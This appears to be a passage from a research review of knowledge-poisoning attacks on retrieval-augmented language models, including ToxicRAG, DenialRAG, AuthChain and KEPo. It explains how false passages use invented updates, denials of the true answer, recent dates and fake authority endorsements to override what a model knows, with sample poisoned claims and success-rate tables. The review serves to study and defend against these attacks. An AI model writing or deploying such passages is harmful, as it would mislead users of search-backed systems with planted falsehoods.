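Chen and colleagues instead write a short history of how knowledge about the subject supposedly developed. It begins with neutral background, presents the true answer as the accepted view of its time, suggests that this view rested on limited evidence, and ends with a recent, dated report that gives the target answer. For the iPhone question, the passage might begin with Apple's interest in smaller phones, mention that early accounts gave March 2016, and end with a 2025 industry review that dates the release to April 2015. Because the history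 includes the true answer, its entities connect to the genuine ones in the graph. Chen and colleagues also argue that the intermediate steps make the false ending less surprising to the model.

They tested the attack on three datasets: Graph-Story, with questions about old novels; Graph-Medical, with questions about cancer guidelines; and MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The graph-based systems were GraphRAG and two later designs, LightRAG and HippoRAG 2. The first two offer a local search, which looks for individual entities relevant to the question, and a global search, which ranks whole communities. The table gives average success over the three datasets:

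| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 31.7% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.8% |

PoisonedRAG used five passages per question here, while CorruptRAG and KEPo each used one. CorruptRAG still did better than PoisonedRAG in every graph-based system, and KEPo did better than both.

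On ordinary RAG, however, where the model reads the passage directly, the three attacks perform about equally well. The dated story does no better than CorruptRAG's much simpler claim. KEPo's advantage therefore probably comes from how the story connects to the graph rather than from a dated history being more convincing.

An ablation on Graph-Story supports the same conclusion. With LightRAG's local search, the complete story succeeded on 63.3% of questions. When Chen and colleagues removed the update step, which leads from the true answer to the false one and presents the true answer as out of date, success fell to 46.5%. But removing the step from the background to the true answer, which casts no doubt on the true answer, lowered success about as much, to 45.4%. In global search, removing the update step lowered success by 17.5 points, compared with 12 for the background step.

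Both cuts also shorten the passage, and Chen and colleagues found that success rises quickly with length up to about 100 words. So the ablation shows that a longer, better connected story works better in a graph, but it remains uncertain how much the update claim contributes.

### Invented events and a claimed consensus

CorruptRAG claims that the answer has changed but doesn't explain why. *ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, invents events to explain the change, then lists institutions that supposedly agree on the new answer.

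One example concerns the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*, in which Greg Wise played Mr. Willoughby. According to the poisoned passage, cast lists used to credit Wise, but newly discovered studio contracts revealed a mistake, and several film organisations now recognise Hugh Grant in the role. Grant is a plausible substitute because he was also in the film.

The attack had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in all twelve combinations of dataset and model. The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B:

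| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicRAG success | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |
| Best rival's success | 80–83% | 67–70% | 58–62% |
| Clean passages in the collection | 115–127 | 200 | 9,139 |
| Questions for which a poisoned passage was among the top five | 100% | 100% | 66% |

The collections were tiny. The full Natural Questions collection has more than 2.6 million passages, but this experiment kept only those marked as relevant to the 100 target questions, little more than one per question, and added 100 poisoned passages. Nearly half the passages in the collection were false, as were nearly half of those the retriever returned, although at most one false passage in each prompt was about the question being asked. A poisoned passage typically had to outweigh only one true passage, which is much easier than what Zhang and colleagues' experiments required.

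The lower success on MS-MARCO looks like a retrieval problem. The system found a poisoned passage for only 66% of the questions and gave the target answer for about 62%, so the model nearly always gave that answer when a poisoned passage was in the prompt. PoisonedRAG's passages reached the prompt for 88% of the questions, but the models gave the target answer for only 34% to 43%. These retrieval figures are rough, because they also count passages planted for other questions. The contrast is still large, which suggests that ToxicRAG's passages are considerably more persuasive than bare assertions, at least to small models.

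ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival is much less certain. The margin ranges from 0 to 11 points, and each figure comes from a single run on 100 questions. The software also didn't guarantee that the different attacks were tested on the same questions. A comparison of retrievers in the same paper repeats the main setup for Llama 3 8B, with apparently identical settings, but gives 71%, 70% and 56% on the three datasets, compared with 88%, 80% and 62% in the main results. The unexplained 17-point difference on Natural Questions is larger than any of the margins, and 71% would have put ToxicRAG behind two of its rivals there.

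It is also unclear which part of the passage makes the attack succeed. *ToxicRAG* does not test passages with the invented events removed, or with the events kept and the institutions removed. The strongest competing attack on Natural Questions and HotpotQA was AuthChain, which supports the target answer with a chain of evidence and an authority cue. As implemented for this comparison, AuthChain's passages also include a recent-looking date or bulletin, so both attacks use recency cues. ToxicRAG's passages can also be up to 220 words long, compared with about 30 for CorruptRAG's prose version. The invented explanation may well help, but a longer passage with more institutions might have worked as well without it.

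### Dates on their own

A date is the simplest recency cue, because an attacker can add one without mentioning the true answer. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and Chen (2025) put artificial publication dates in front of passages from two standard search collections, leaving the text otherwise unchanged. They then asked seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, to rank the passages by relevance.

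All seven models moved passages with recent dates up the ranking. The average publication year of the top ten shifted forward by up to 4.78 years, and individual passages moved by up to 95 places. When the models chose between two equally relevant passages, adding dates reversed up to 25% of their preferences on average. The effect was smaller in larger models, but every model showed it.

This matters directly for systems that use a language model to reorder search results before answering, because a false date could help a poisoned passage reach the prompt. But it is only indirect evidence about whether a model gives up what it knows. A model may rank a newer passage higher because users generally want newer passages, and still keep its own answer when the passage contradicts it.

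Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this, because they measured the models' answers after deleting the word "latest". But they left "outdated" in and didn't limit the test to facts the models knew. Neither study shows whether a recent date alone would make a model abandon an answer it knows.

### Facts that change and facts that can't

Update framing sounds most natural for facts that change, such as who holds an office. A birthplace can't go out of date, so a sensible reader should be suspicious of a claim that it has. If the same were true of models, the framing would work much better on changeable facts than on fixed ones.

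The attacks also work on facts that can't change. Zhang and colleagues' successful examples include passages claiming that the mitochondrion has replaced the nucleus as the centre of heredity in a cell, and that Brazil, not Uruguay, hosted and won the first football World Cup. With GPT-4o-mini, their template failed on only 3 of 100 Natural Questions items, so it must have worked on nearly all of the fixed facts in that sample. Similar examples in *ToxicRAG* include a model accepting that a university founded in 1890 dates from 1955 and a model agreeing that a wrist sprain now lets people fly.

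"Outdated" can mean that the world has changed, as when a new president takes office, or that people's knowledge of an unchanged world has improved. ToxicRAG's passages use whichever meaning suits the question. Those about a film's cast cite fictitious rediscovered contracts, while those about which months count as early autumn describe a fictitious reform of the meteorological calendar. A story about rediscovered evidence makes a claim about a fixed fact sound possible, but it also implies that the true answer was never right. For a birthplace or a release date, update framing is therefore largely denial framing with an added account of how the answer came to be corrected.

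The framing works on fixed facts, but it may not work equally well on fixed and changeable ones. Two studies from 2024 compared the two kinds directly and reached opposite conclusions.

Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MuLan*, classed facts as changeable or fixed by type of relation, so all facts about who leads an organisation, for example, count as changeable. For each of six models, they selected facts the model had answered correctly and with high confidence, then asked it to imagine a different answer and complete the sentence accordingly. Five of the six models adopted the new answer more often for changeable facts than for fixed facts with a single answer. Llama 2, for example, adopted it for 72.5% of changeable facts and 56.6% of fixed ones. The original LLaMA was the exception, at 58.8% and 71.8%.

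Fierro and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to tell the two kinds of fact apart, with an accuracy of 85% to 89% for facts with a single answer. A classifier given only the wording of the sentence templates reached 64%. So these models appear to encode which facts are liable to change, and could in principle respond differently to claims that those facts have been updated.

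Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *DYNAMICQA*. They replaced the true answer in Wikipedia passages with a similar one. Llama 2 adopted the replacement for 78% of fixed facts and 61% of changeable ones, and Mistral and Qwen2 had gaps of about the same size.

*Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) applied each study's measure to the other's data to find out why the two disagree. On *DYNAMICQA*'s measure, a version of the persuasion score that compares whole answers, all three models' answers still shifted more for *MuLan*'s changeable facts than for its fixed ones, even though Dey and colleagues had replaced the requests to imagine something with realistic, Wikipedia-style passages. *MuLan*'s measure gave mixed results on *DYNAMICQA*'s data. The choice of facts therefore seems to explain more of the disagreement than the choice of measure.

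There is good reason to trust *MuLan*'s sorting more. Marjanović and colleagues counted a fact in *DYNAMICQA* as changeable if its Wikidata entry had more than one edit. Dey and colleagues point out that this puts many stable facts in the wrong group, such as who directed a film, which doesn't change however often editors correct the entry. After fixing an error in the original scoring code, they also found that the models answered only 12% to 23% of *DYNAMICQA*'s fixed and changeable questions correctly without a passage. So most of the "persuaded" cases involved no known fact, whereas *MuLan* tested only facts that the models had memorised.

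Changeable facts are probably somewhat easier to override. But *MuLan* and *DYNAMICQA* both used 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old, and neither used update framing. *MuLan* prompts the model to suppose something, and *DYNAMICQA* gives it passages that just state a different answer. Fouilhé and colleagues treated capitals and similar facts as stable in their newer tests, so those tests don't address the question. The attack studies do use update framing, but they don't report results separately for changeable and stable facts.

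KEPo's results are weak evidence on this question. In most systems, its dated story succeeded at least as often on nineteenth-century novels, whose plots can't change, as on cancer guidelines, which do. But the benchmark deliberately favours lesser-known novels, to limit overlap with training data, so the models probably remembered little about them that they could give up. CorruptRAG and PoisonedRAG also did better on the novels in most systems, which suggests that those questions were easier to attack.

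A direct test would take facts of both kinds that a model demonstrably knows and show it two passages about each, one with update framing and one with a bare assertion. The quantity of interest is

D = (U_c − B_c) − (U_f − B_f),

where U and B are the attack success rates with update framing and with a bare assertion, and the subscripts c and f stand for changeable and fixed facts. If D is well above zero, the framing gains more when the fact could really have changed. If D is near zero, the model isn't checking whether an update is possible. The two groups would also need equal memory strength, because models tend to hold changeable facts less firmly. In *MuLan*, Llama 2's average confidence was 0.28 for changeable facts and 0.55 for fixed ones. None of these studies reports such a comparison, so it remains unknown whether models find a false update more believable when the fact is one that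 changes.

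## Does it help a false passage to name the true answer and deny it?

A poisoned passage that names the true answer and denies it could help the model recall that answer, or it could give the model a reason to reject it. Helping the model recall the answer may do little to weaken the attack, because the question alone may already trigger that recall.

Zhurekbay and colleagues built DenialRAG to test whether denying the true answer works. *RAG Security*, a project page from their university, Lawrence Technological University, describes a similar attack as turning a knowledge conflict into a "knowledge correction".

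They present this as a departure from earlier one-passage attacks, which they say avoid the true answer or treat it only indirectly. That description broadly fits PoisonedRAG but not CorruptRAG. One of Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG passages, for example, names the true number of seasons of *The OC*, four, and rejects it in favour of six, and GPT-4o-mini answered six. DenialRAG adds a specific reason for rejecting the true answer and an experiment that tests the parts of the passage separately.

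### A passage in four parts

Zhurekbay and colleagues' main example is the question of how many episodes there are in season 4 of *Chicago Fire*. The true answer is 23 and the target answer is 24. The passage has four parts:

- The opening statement gives 24 as the number of episodes, along with the dates on which the season began and ended.
- The next sentence repeats the question's key terms, which helps the retriever find the passage.
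- The denial calls 23 a common misconception and blames earlier summaries that counted the two-part finale as one episode.
- The closing sentence appeals to updated network and production records, which supposedly verify the count of 24.

The invented explanation fits the numbers exactly, since counting two episodes as one would turn 24 into 23. It also accounts for any clean passage that gives 23, and for the model's own memory of that number. Update framing also explains away the true answer, by presenting it as outdated. Denial and update framing overlap here because Zhurekbay and colleagues allow the denial to present the true answer as either a misconception or an outdated value.

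### How much the denial contributes

Zhurekbay and colleagues changed one element of the passage at a time to see which elements mattered. The table shows the average attack success rate across four models: Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash.

| Version of the passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 79.0% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| One bare sentence of denial | 75.8% | 73.5% | 62.8% |
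| Denial without naming the true answer | 70.8% | 70.2% | 58.5% |
| Denial moved to the end | 65.0% | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| No denial | 58.5% | 64.2% | 52.0% |

Removing the denial lowered success by 13 to 21 points. The remaining text was close to a bare assertion and did only 3 to 7 points better than the one-passage form of PoisonedRAG on the same four models.

A single sentence denying the true answer recovered most of the loss, adding 9 to 17 points. The invented explanation added only another 3 to 7 points, and some of that may come from the appeal to official records, which the one-sentence version also seems to have dropped.

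These averages hide a difference between the models, which shows up when the three datasets are averaged for each model instead:

| Model | No denial | One bare sentence | Full passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 87% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 83% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 40% | 51% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 61% | 74% |

For the first three models, one flat sentence of denial produced nearly all of the gain. For GPT-5-mini, the rest of the correction added 12 points, about twice as much as the flat sentence. On MS-MARCO, the flat sentence didn't help against GPT-5-mini (47%, compared with 48% for no denial), while the full passage reached 67%. This is only one model and 100 questions per dataset, but it suggests that a denial without a reason isn't enough for every model.

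A denial that left the true answer unnamed worked 7 to 12 points worse than one that named it, even though it kept the story about earlier sources being wrong. The opposite would be expected if naming the answer reminded models of what they knew. The single sentence that named the answer beat the unnamed denial on all three datasets. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that an unnamed correction isn't tied to the particular answer the model would otherwise give. For example, a remark that earlier summaries miscounted the episodes does little to rule out 23 unless it mentions that number.

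Substring matching could exaggerate this advantage, because it counts a reply as a successful attack even if the reply mentions 24 only to reject it. Zhurekbay and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Moving the denial to the end made the passage 9 to 14 points less effective, a larger drop than removing the explanation caused. This is surprising because the denial was already third of the four parts. Zhurekbay and colleagues think a late denial gives the model more chance to recover the correct answer. It may also matter that the original passage ends by reaffirming 24, while the rearranged one ends by discussing 23. Zhang and colleagues' template was also less effective when the remark about outdated sources came last.

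All of these rates depend on both how often the retriever found the passage and how often the passage then misled the model, because each version had to reach the top five on its own. Changing the text changes its vector, which can affect its rank, and Zhurekbay and colleagues don't report how often the retriever found each version. On Natural Questions, failed retrieval probably lowered the full passage's success rate very little. When they guaranteed it a place among the five passages, it succeeded on 89% of questions with Mistral and 88% with Llama, the same as in the main experiment. The versions without a denial may have been harder to retrieve.

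Removing the denial also shortens the passage, and longer passages can be more persuasive whatever they contain. But the one-sentence version did nearly as well as the full passage on two of the three datasets, so length is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Naming the true answer could still make the attack less effective on the strongest models by reminding them of it. DenialRAG lost more of its success between the smaller and larger models than any of the four rival attacks did, and Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that an explicit denial gives a strong model a clear claim to check against its memory. They didn't run the ablation on GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, so we don't know whether leaving the true answer unnamed would work better on those models.

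### Adding clean passages and moving the poisoned one

A denial might work only when little else in the prompt contradicts it. Zhurekbay and colleagues therefore varied the number of passages in the prompt, always including the poisoned one. They did this only for Natural Questions and two small open models:

| Total passages in the prompt | Success with Mistral-7B | Success with Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
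| 1 | 87% | 86% |
| 3 | 87% | 90% |
| 5 | 89% | 88% |
| 10 | 93% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 83% |

Adding 19 clean passages made little difference. The changes were small enough to be due to chance, and they went in opposite directions for the two models.

However, the clean passages were just the retriever's next-best results, and many probably didn't contain the true answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't add extra passages that supported the true answer, a harder test that Zhang and colleagues ran on CorruptRAG.

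They also moved the poisoned passage through each of the five positions in the prompt. The success rate stayed between 93% and 95% with Mistral and between 89% and 93% with Llama, with no trend from the first position to the last. So the order of sentences within the passage seems to matter more than the passage's position among the others.

Neither test included a version without the denial. The effect of a bare assertion might depend just as little on its place in the prompt, so these results don't show that the denial was responsible.

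### Denial without a replacement

DenialRAG always offers 24 as the answer when it denies 23. Du and colleagues had earlier tested simpler denials, which rule out one answer without offering another. For each of 122 topics, they compared plain statements, such as that a certain city is a country's capital, with statements that it is not. They placed each statement before a question and used their persuasion score to measure how far it shifted the model's answer probabilities.

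With the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the plain and negated statements had significantly different scores for 88% of topics with yes–no questions and 74% with open questions. But the negated statement shifted the probabilities more than the plain one for some topics and less for others. Pythia models of other sizes showed a similar pattern. For yes–no questions, Du and colleagues suspect that the word "not" may simply make the model more likely to answer "no".

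We can learn fairly little about attacks from this result, because the persuasion score doesn't show which answer became more likely, and Du and colleagues generated the statements at random, so the answer they denied was probably rarely the one the model remembered. The result does suggest that negation alone doesn't reliably persuade models. DenialRAG's advantage may depend on pairing the denial with a replacement, but Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't test a passage that denied the true answer without giving the target answer.

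### Retraction

A false passage can claim that the true answer has been retracted, which goes further than denying it. For example, a passage reporting that Apple has withdrawn the announcement that gave the March date for the iPhone SE could discredit every clean passage that relies on that announcement, while an ordinary denial would only contradict them.

No study appears to have tested whether a false retraction leads a model to abandon a fact it has been shown to know. The closest evidence is about whether models know of real retractions and whether they act on notices about a document's status.

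Models know very little about real retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly claimed that the article had not been retracted. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong, even when detailed. The opposite mistake was rare, with 28 false claims of retraction based on the title and abstract among 34,070 unretracted articles.

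Training data offers one explanation. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted ones. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. A model trained on such a collection would often learn a paper's claims without learning that the paper was retracted. It couldn't safely dismiss a retraction notice just because it was unfamiliar, since most genuine notices would be unfamiliar too.

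Consumer AI tools have similar trouble. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested nine freely available tools, and the best, ChatGPT 5, handled only 8 of 15 retracted articles correctly. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots with 93 questions drawn from retracted stem-cell articles. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted work, and Grok 3 based 53. DeepSeek did so only once, but it may just have been worse at finding the article behind each question. ChatGPT was the best at finding these articles.

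These tests show that models often miss retractions, but not what a model does when a notice is in its prompt. *Stale-Document Poisoning* comes closer to testing this, using true notices about 50 official recommendations that had since changed. Each model saw each old document twice, once with a date on which the recommendation still applied and once with a later date. It then chose between the old answer and the current one.

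When the prompt included only the dates, the models seldom changed their answers as they should have. Adding a prose statement of when the old evidence stopped applying made Qwen2.5 72B switch to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47. Their smaller versions improved less. So a clear notice that a document no longer applies can be very effective, at least when the model is large and has only two answers to choose from.

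False notices can be just as effective, judging by Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. They asked models to check answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new documents, with any direct statement of the replacement taken out of the abstracts, so in most cases they had to infer it. Shah and colleagues then added one line from an official-looking amendment record. In 24 cases, the line wrongly reported that the old standard was still in force:

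| Model | Replaced standards caught from the texts alone | Caught with the false line added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

One false line made the models miss replacements they could otherwise work out. When the line correctly reported a replacement, the models caught it nearly every time.

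A false retraction makes the opposite error, reporting that a valid source is no longer valid. Shah and colleagues didn't test false retractions, but the models would probably follow many of them, since they followed both true reports that a document had been replaced and false reports that one was still in force.

However, the notice's effect may depend on how authoritative it seems. When Shah and colleagues presented the same line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the catches they had lost, although Claude's improvement could be chance. Gemma recovered few. An attacker's notice would appear in an ordinary retrieved passage rather than in the system's own records, so it might influence models less than the amendment record did.

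An older experiment used a false report of withdrawal directly, but put it in the question. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked models for the year in which the US Supreme Court overruled a case that it had never overruled, and counted any uncritical answer as a mistake. The models generally tended to accept such false premises. But the false claim came from the user, and a question that asks only for the year invites the models to take the overruling for granted.

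### Whether a correction removes the earlier claim

A retraction often appears in the same prompt as the claim it withdraws. If a poisoned passage reports that Apple withdrew the March date, the clean passages still contain that date, and the model can use it.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested how much a statement still influences a model after it has been corrected. In one of the 200 test items, the first sentence puts a meeting on Thursday and the second corrects the day to Monday. Ding then measured how likely the model was to name each day when asked to confirm. In the control version, the first sentence puts a dinner on Thursday instead, so the model sees the word "Thursday" without reading that the meeting is then.

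In eight of the nine open models, the earlier claim still raised the odds of Thursday over Monday, by a factor of roughly 2 to 10 compared with the control. The correction clearly hadn't cancelled the claim's effect, though this effect needn't change the final answer if Monday was far ahead to begin with.

Ding also blocked the models from directly using the withdrawn statement when they answered. Six of the nine were still biased toward the old value, because their representations of the later text, including the correction, already contained that value.

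The same persistence appears in conversations. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight models in dialogues where a user makes a request, such as a booking, and then changes a detail. They hid the user's original mention of the detail from the model and measured how much support the old value lost relative to the new one. The loss averaged 14.7 units of log-probability when the original detail still applied and 6.3 when the user had since replaced it. The replaced detail therefore still had considerable influence, though less than one that still applied.

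Some of these models had difficulty choosing the current value. Dokme and Heck wrote pairs of dialogues containing the same two values, where only a closing cue determined which one applied. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model chose correctly in both dialogues for 72% of the pairs, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so for 3%.

In both studies, the old and new values came from the prompt, so neither measures how well a correction overrides parametric memory. They do suggest that, among retrieved passages, a false retraction is unlikely to cancel the clean passages completely, and a true correction placed after a poisoned passage is unlikely to cancel the falsehood. Ding concludes that adding a correction is less effective than deleting the text it corrects.

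## Do models believe a falsehood sooner when an authority is cited for it?

In Shah and colleagues' test, a false notice usually did more damage when it looked official. An attacker can try for a similar effect with an authority cue. In a false passage about the iPhone SE, for example, the attacker might write that a technology museum has confirmed the date of 15 April 2015, or cite a history of Apple that doesn't exist. Unlike a denial, the cue doesn't require the attacker to know or mention the true answer.

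A passage can cite an authority without coming from one. Anyone can write that a museum confirmed a date, but it's much harder to publish the claim on the museum's own website. Some studies add endorsements to a passage's text and others change its source label, so their results aren't directly comparable.

### An endorsement inside the passage

AuthChain, which Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *One Shot Dominance*, puts the endorsement in the text. They argue that a single false passage tends to fail because the other retrieved passages agree with each other, and because models favour answers that match their own memory. The AuthChain passage has a part aimed at each problem:

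- The evidence chain mentions every element of the question and connects them all to the target answer, so that it competes well with passages that cover only some of them.
- The authority text names an institution suited to the topic and reports that it has recently confirmed the target answer.

For the iPhone question, the evidence chain would connect Apple, the phone and its release to April 2015, and the authority text might describe the museum's recent review of company records. Unlike PoisonedRAG's passage, this one doesn't copy the question.

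Chang and colleagues planted one passage per question in a system that retrieves five, using 100 questions from each of the three usual datasets. They also planted each part of the passage separately. The table gives the average attack success rate over six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3), with the share of planted passages that reached the top five in brackets:

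| Planted passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 56% (97%) | 60% (100%) | 45% (93%) |
| Evidence chain only | 62% (93%) | 73% (99%) | 57% (89%) |
| Authority text only | 55% (65%) | 77% (99%) | 58% (68%) |
| AuthChain (both parts) | 78% (94%) | 87% (98%) | 82% (91%) |

Adding the authority text to the evidence chain raised success by 15 to 25 points. Alone, the authority text did no better than the chain, and on Natural Questions it did worse, but the retriever missed about a third of the authority-only passages on two of the datasets. Dividing each success rate by the retrieval rate roughly measures how persuasive a passage was once the model saw it. By that measure, the authority text succeeded 78% to 85% of the time and the evidence chain 64% to 73%. On Natural Questions, the full passage did no better than the authority text by this measure,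 so the chain seems to have helped mainly by getting the passage retrieved.

AuthChain's success against GPT-3.5 fell when three rounds of related dialogue came before the target question, from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and by 17 to 20 points on the other two datasets. Chang and colleagues suspect that the dialogue supplied some support for the correct answer. All six models are now old, and Zhurekbay and colleagues found that AuthChain had no clear advantage over a bare assertion on GPT-5.5.

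### Authority text against facts a model knew

The main experiment didn't establish what the models knew, but Chang and colleagues ran a smaller one that did, at least for GPT-3.5. From 600 HotpotQA questions, they kept the 118 that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents. They made a false version of a genuine document for each question by changing the correct answer to a wrong one, then made a second version by adding authority text. Each false document competed with genuine documents that gave the true answer, and the table shows how often the false answer won as the share of genuine documents grew:

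| Model and false document | 50% genuine | 67% genuine | 75% genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answer changed | 37.6% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5, authority text added | 71.7% | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4, answer changed | 41.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4, authority text added | 55.4% | 40.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o, answer changed | 17.9% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o, authority text added | 55.5% | 43.5% | 46.1% |

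These are large effects. When three-quarters of the documents gave the true answer, GPT-4o almost never adopted the plain falsehood, but it adopted the endorsed one nearly half the time. The endorsement overcame both the other documents and, presumably, the model's memory. (Chang and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o knew whatever GPT-3.5 knew. That's plausible for most trivia, but they didn't check it.)

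It is much less clear that the institution was responsible. The authority text also includes a recent date, a recency cue like those used in update framing. It states the target answer a second time, in terms close to the question, because Chang and colleagues wrote it to match the question's main elements. The plain document had none of these advantages. It was a genuine text with one answer swapped, and the rest of it may still have fitted the true answer better. A fair control would add a sentence of the same length that restates the false answer without naming anyone. Without that control, the experiment shows that this kind of endorsement works, but not how much of the effect comes from the authority.

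### The same claim under different sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source much more carefully. They started with 373 fictional entities, including people, places and organisations, and changed one attribute at a time, such as a person's date of birth or a company's headquarters, to an equally plausible value. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. They showed each pair to 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, as two tables that differed only in the disputed value, and asked each model to choose between the values.

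The sources were fictional too. An invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user appeared as the source of each table. For one pair of tables, the source preference is

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C),

where P(A | C) is the probability that the model chooses the value in table A when neither table has a source, and P(A | C′) is the same probability once both have one. Suppose a model chooses A with a probability of 50% at first, and of 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. Its preference for the agency is then 15 points. Subtracting the first probability removes any liking the model had for one of the values themselves. Schuster and colleagues averaged the score over all the pairs and presented every pair in both orders, since models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

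All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked as having no source available. When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models preferred both government and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. Every model also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but an academic title made only a slight difference.

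Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, preferred a government source to no source by 29.6 points but to a social media user by only 3.4, so having a named source mattered far more than which source it was. That might help an attacker, who can always name a source. However, a label saying that no source is available may itself make a table look suspect, and ordinary passages don't carry such a label. Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the ranking.

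Models didn't always favour the source they said was more credible. Schuster and colleagues asked them directly which of two sources was more credible, across 195 combinations of model and contrast. In 139 of these, the answer showed the same preference as the model's choices between tables, only more strongly, and in 38 it showed the opposite preference.

Forcing models to choose between two answers could have exaggerated these results, so the researchers repeated the main comparison with a third option, that the question couldn't be answered. Most models seldom chose it, even though the tables alone gave them no basis for deciding between the other two. Of the 13 models, 11 still produced the same ranking.

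Because none of the entities exist, the models had no prior knowledge of them to abandon. The experiment therefore shows that a source label can affect which of two conflicting passages a model accepts, but not that it would override a fact the model knows. A government label might lead a model to choose one of two birth dates for a person it has never heard of, yet have no effect on a date it knows well. The labels also identified each table's source, which an attacker usually can't control. Models might give less weight to an endorsement inside a passage from an unknown website.

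### Relevance and references

An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that citations sway models at all. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious yes–no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with real web paragraphs on both sides. A model saw one paragraph for each answer and had to choose an answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of trials in which the model chose the answer it supported, counting both presentation orders and at least five different opposing paragraphs.

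They then edited the paragraphs that supported "yes" and measured how the win rate changed. Some edits imitated features that make text more credible to people, such as scientific references, extra information and a more objective tone. Others made the paragraph more obviously relevant to the question, for example by stating the question at the start, adding keywords, or inserting a sentence that made the paragraph's position clear. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

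Compared with the control, adding references or using a neutral tone made little difference to win rates or lowered them, while the relevance edits raised them substantially. The five models were Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant. In a separate analysis of the unedited paragraphs, similarity between the paragraph and the question predicted the winner well for every model except GPT-4.

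The attacks that open with the target question do so to help the passage get retrieved, but stating the question apparently also makes the passage more persuasive after retrieval. Wan and colleagues saw a benefit from stating the question even though they put their paragraphs straight into the prompt, so the retriever couldn't explain it.

AuthChain's authority text also states the answer directly in the question's own terms, much like the relevance edits that worked best for Wan and colleagues. A model might therefore respond strongly to the text even if the institution it names has little effect, so AuthChain's success doesn't necessarily contradict their findings.

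The citations in the two experiments also support different things. A reference added to a paragraph about sweeteners supports some detail of the argument, whereas in the authority text an institution confirms the exact answer. Wan and colleagues chose questions without a settled answer, told the models to use only the text provided, and removed web addresses and publication dates. They tested how models weigh two arguments and, like Schuster and colleagues, did not measure what it takes to override a model's memory.

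### When the authority is the user

"Authority bias" has another meaning in this literature. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) use it for a model's tendency to believe the person asking the question over the documents in the database, with no institution or expert involved.

They took reading passages from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, and made a second version of each with a different answer. One version went into the prompt as retrieved material and the other as part of the user's message. Their misleading ratio is

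R = P(wrong with both passages | right with the true passage alone),

which they calculated once with the falsehood coming from the user and once with it coming from the database. The authority bias is the absolute difference between the two. They defined two similar measures, one for overall errors and one for how often a true passage corrects a mistake.

All six models, including GPT-3.5, Mistral and two versions of Llama 2, were more easily misled by false information from the user than by false information from the database. In the most extreme case, the user's false information caused about three times as many errors. The bias was strongest when the false answer was a real entity of the same type as the true one, and weaker when it was obviously unsuitable, such as a day of the week given as a means of transport.

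Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the bias to undue trust in humans, and they distinguish it from sycophancy because the user expresses no preference for either answer. A simpler explanation is that the model may be following instructions, since the user's message in their test asks it to read the user's own paragraphs and then answer.

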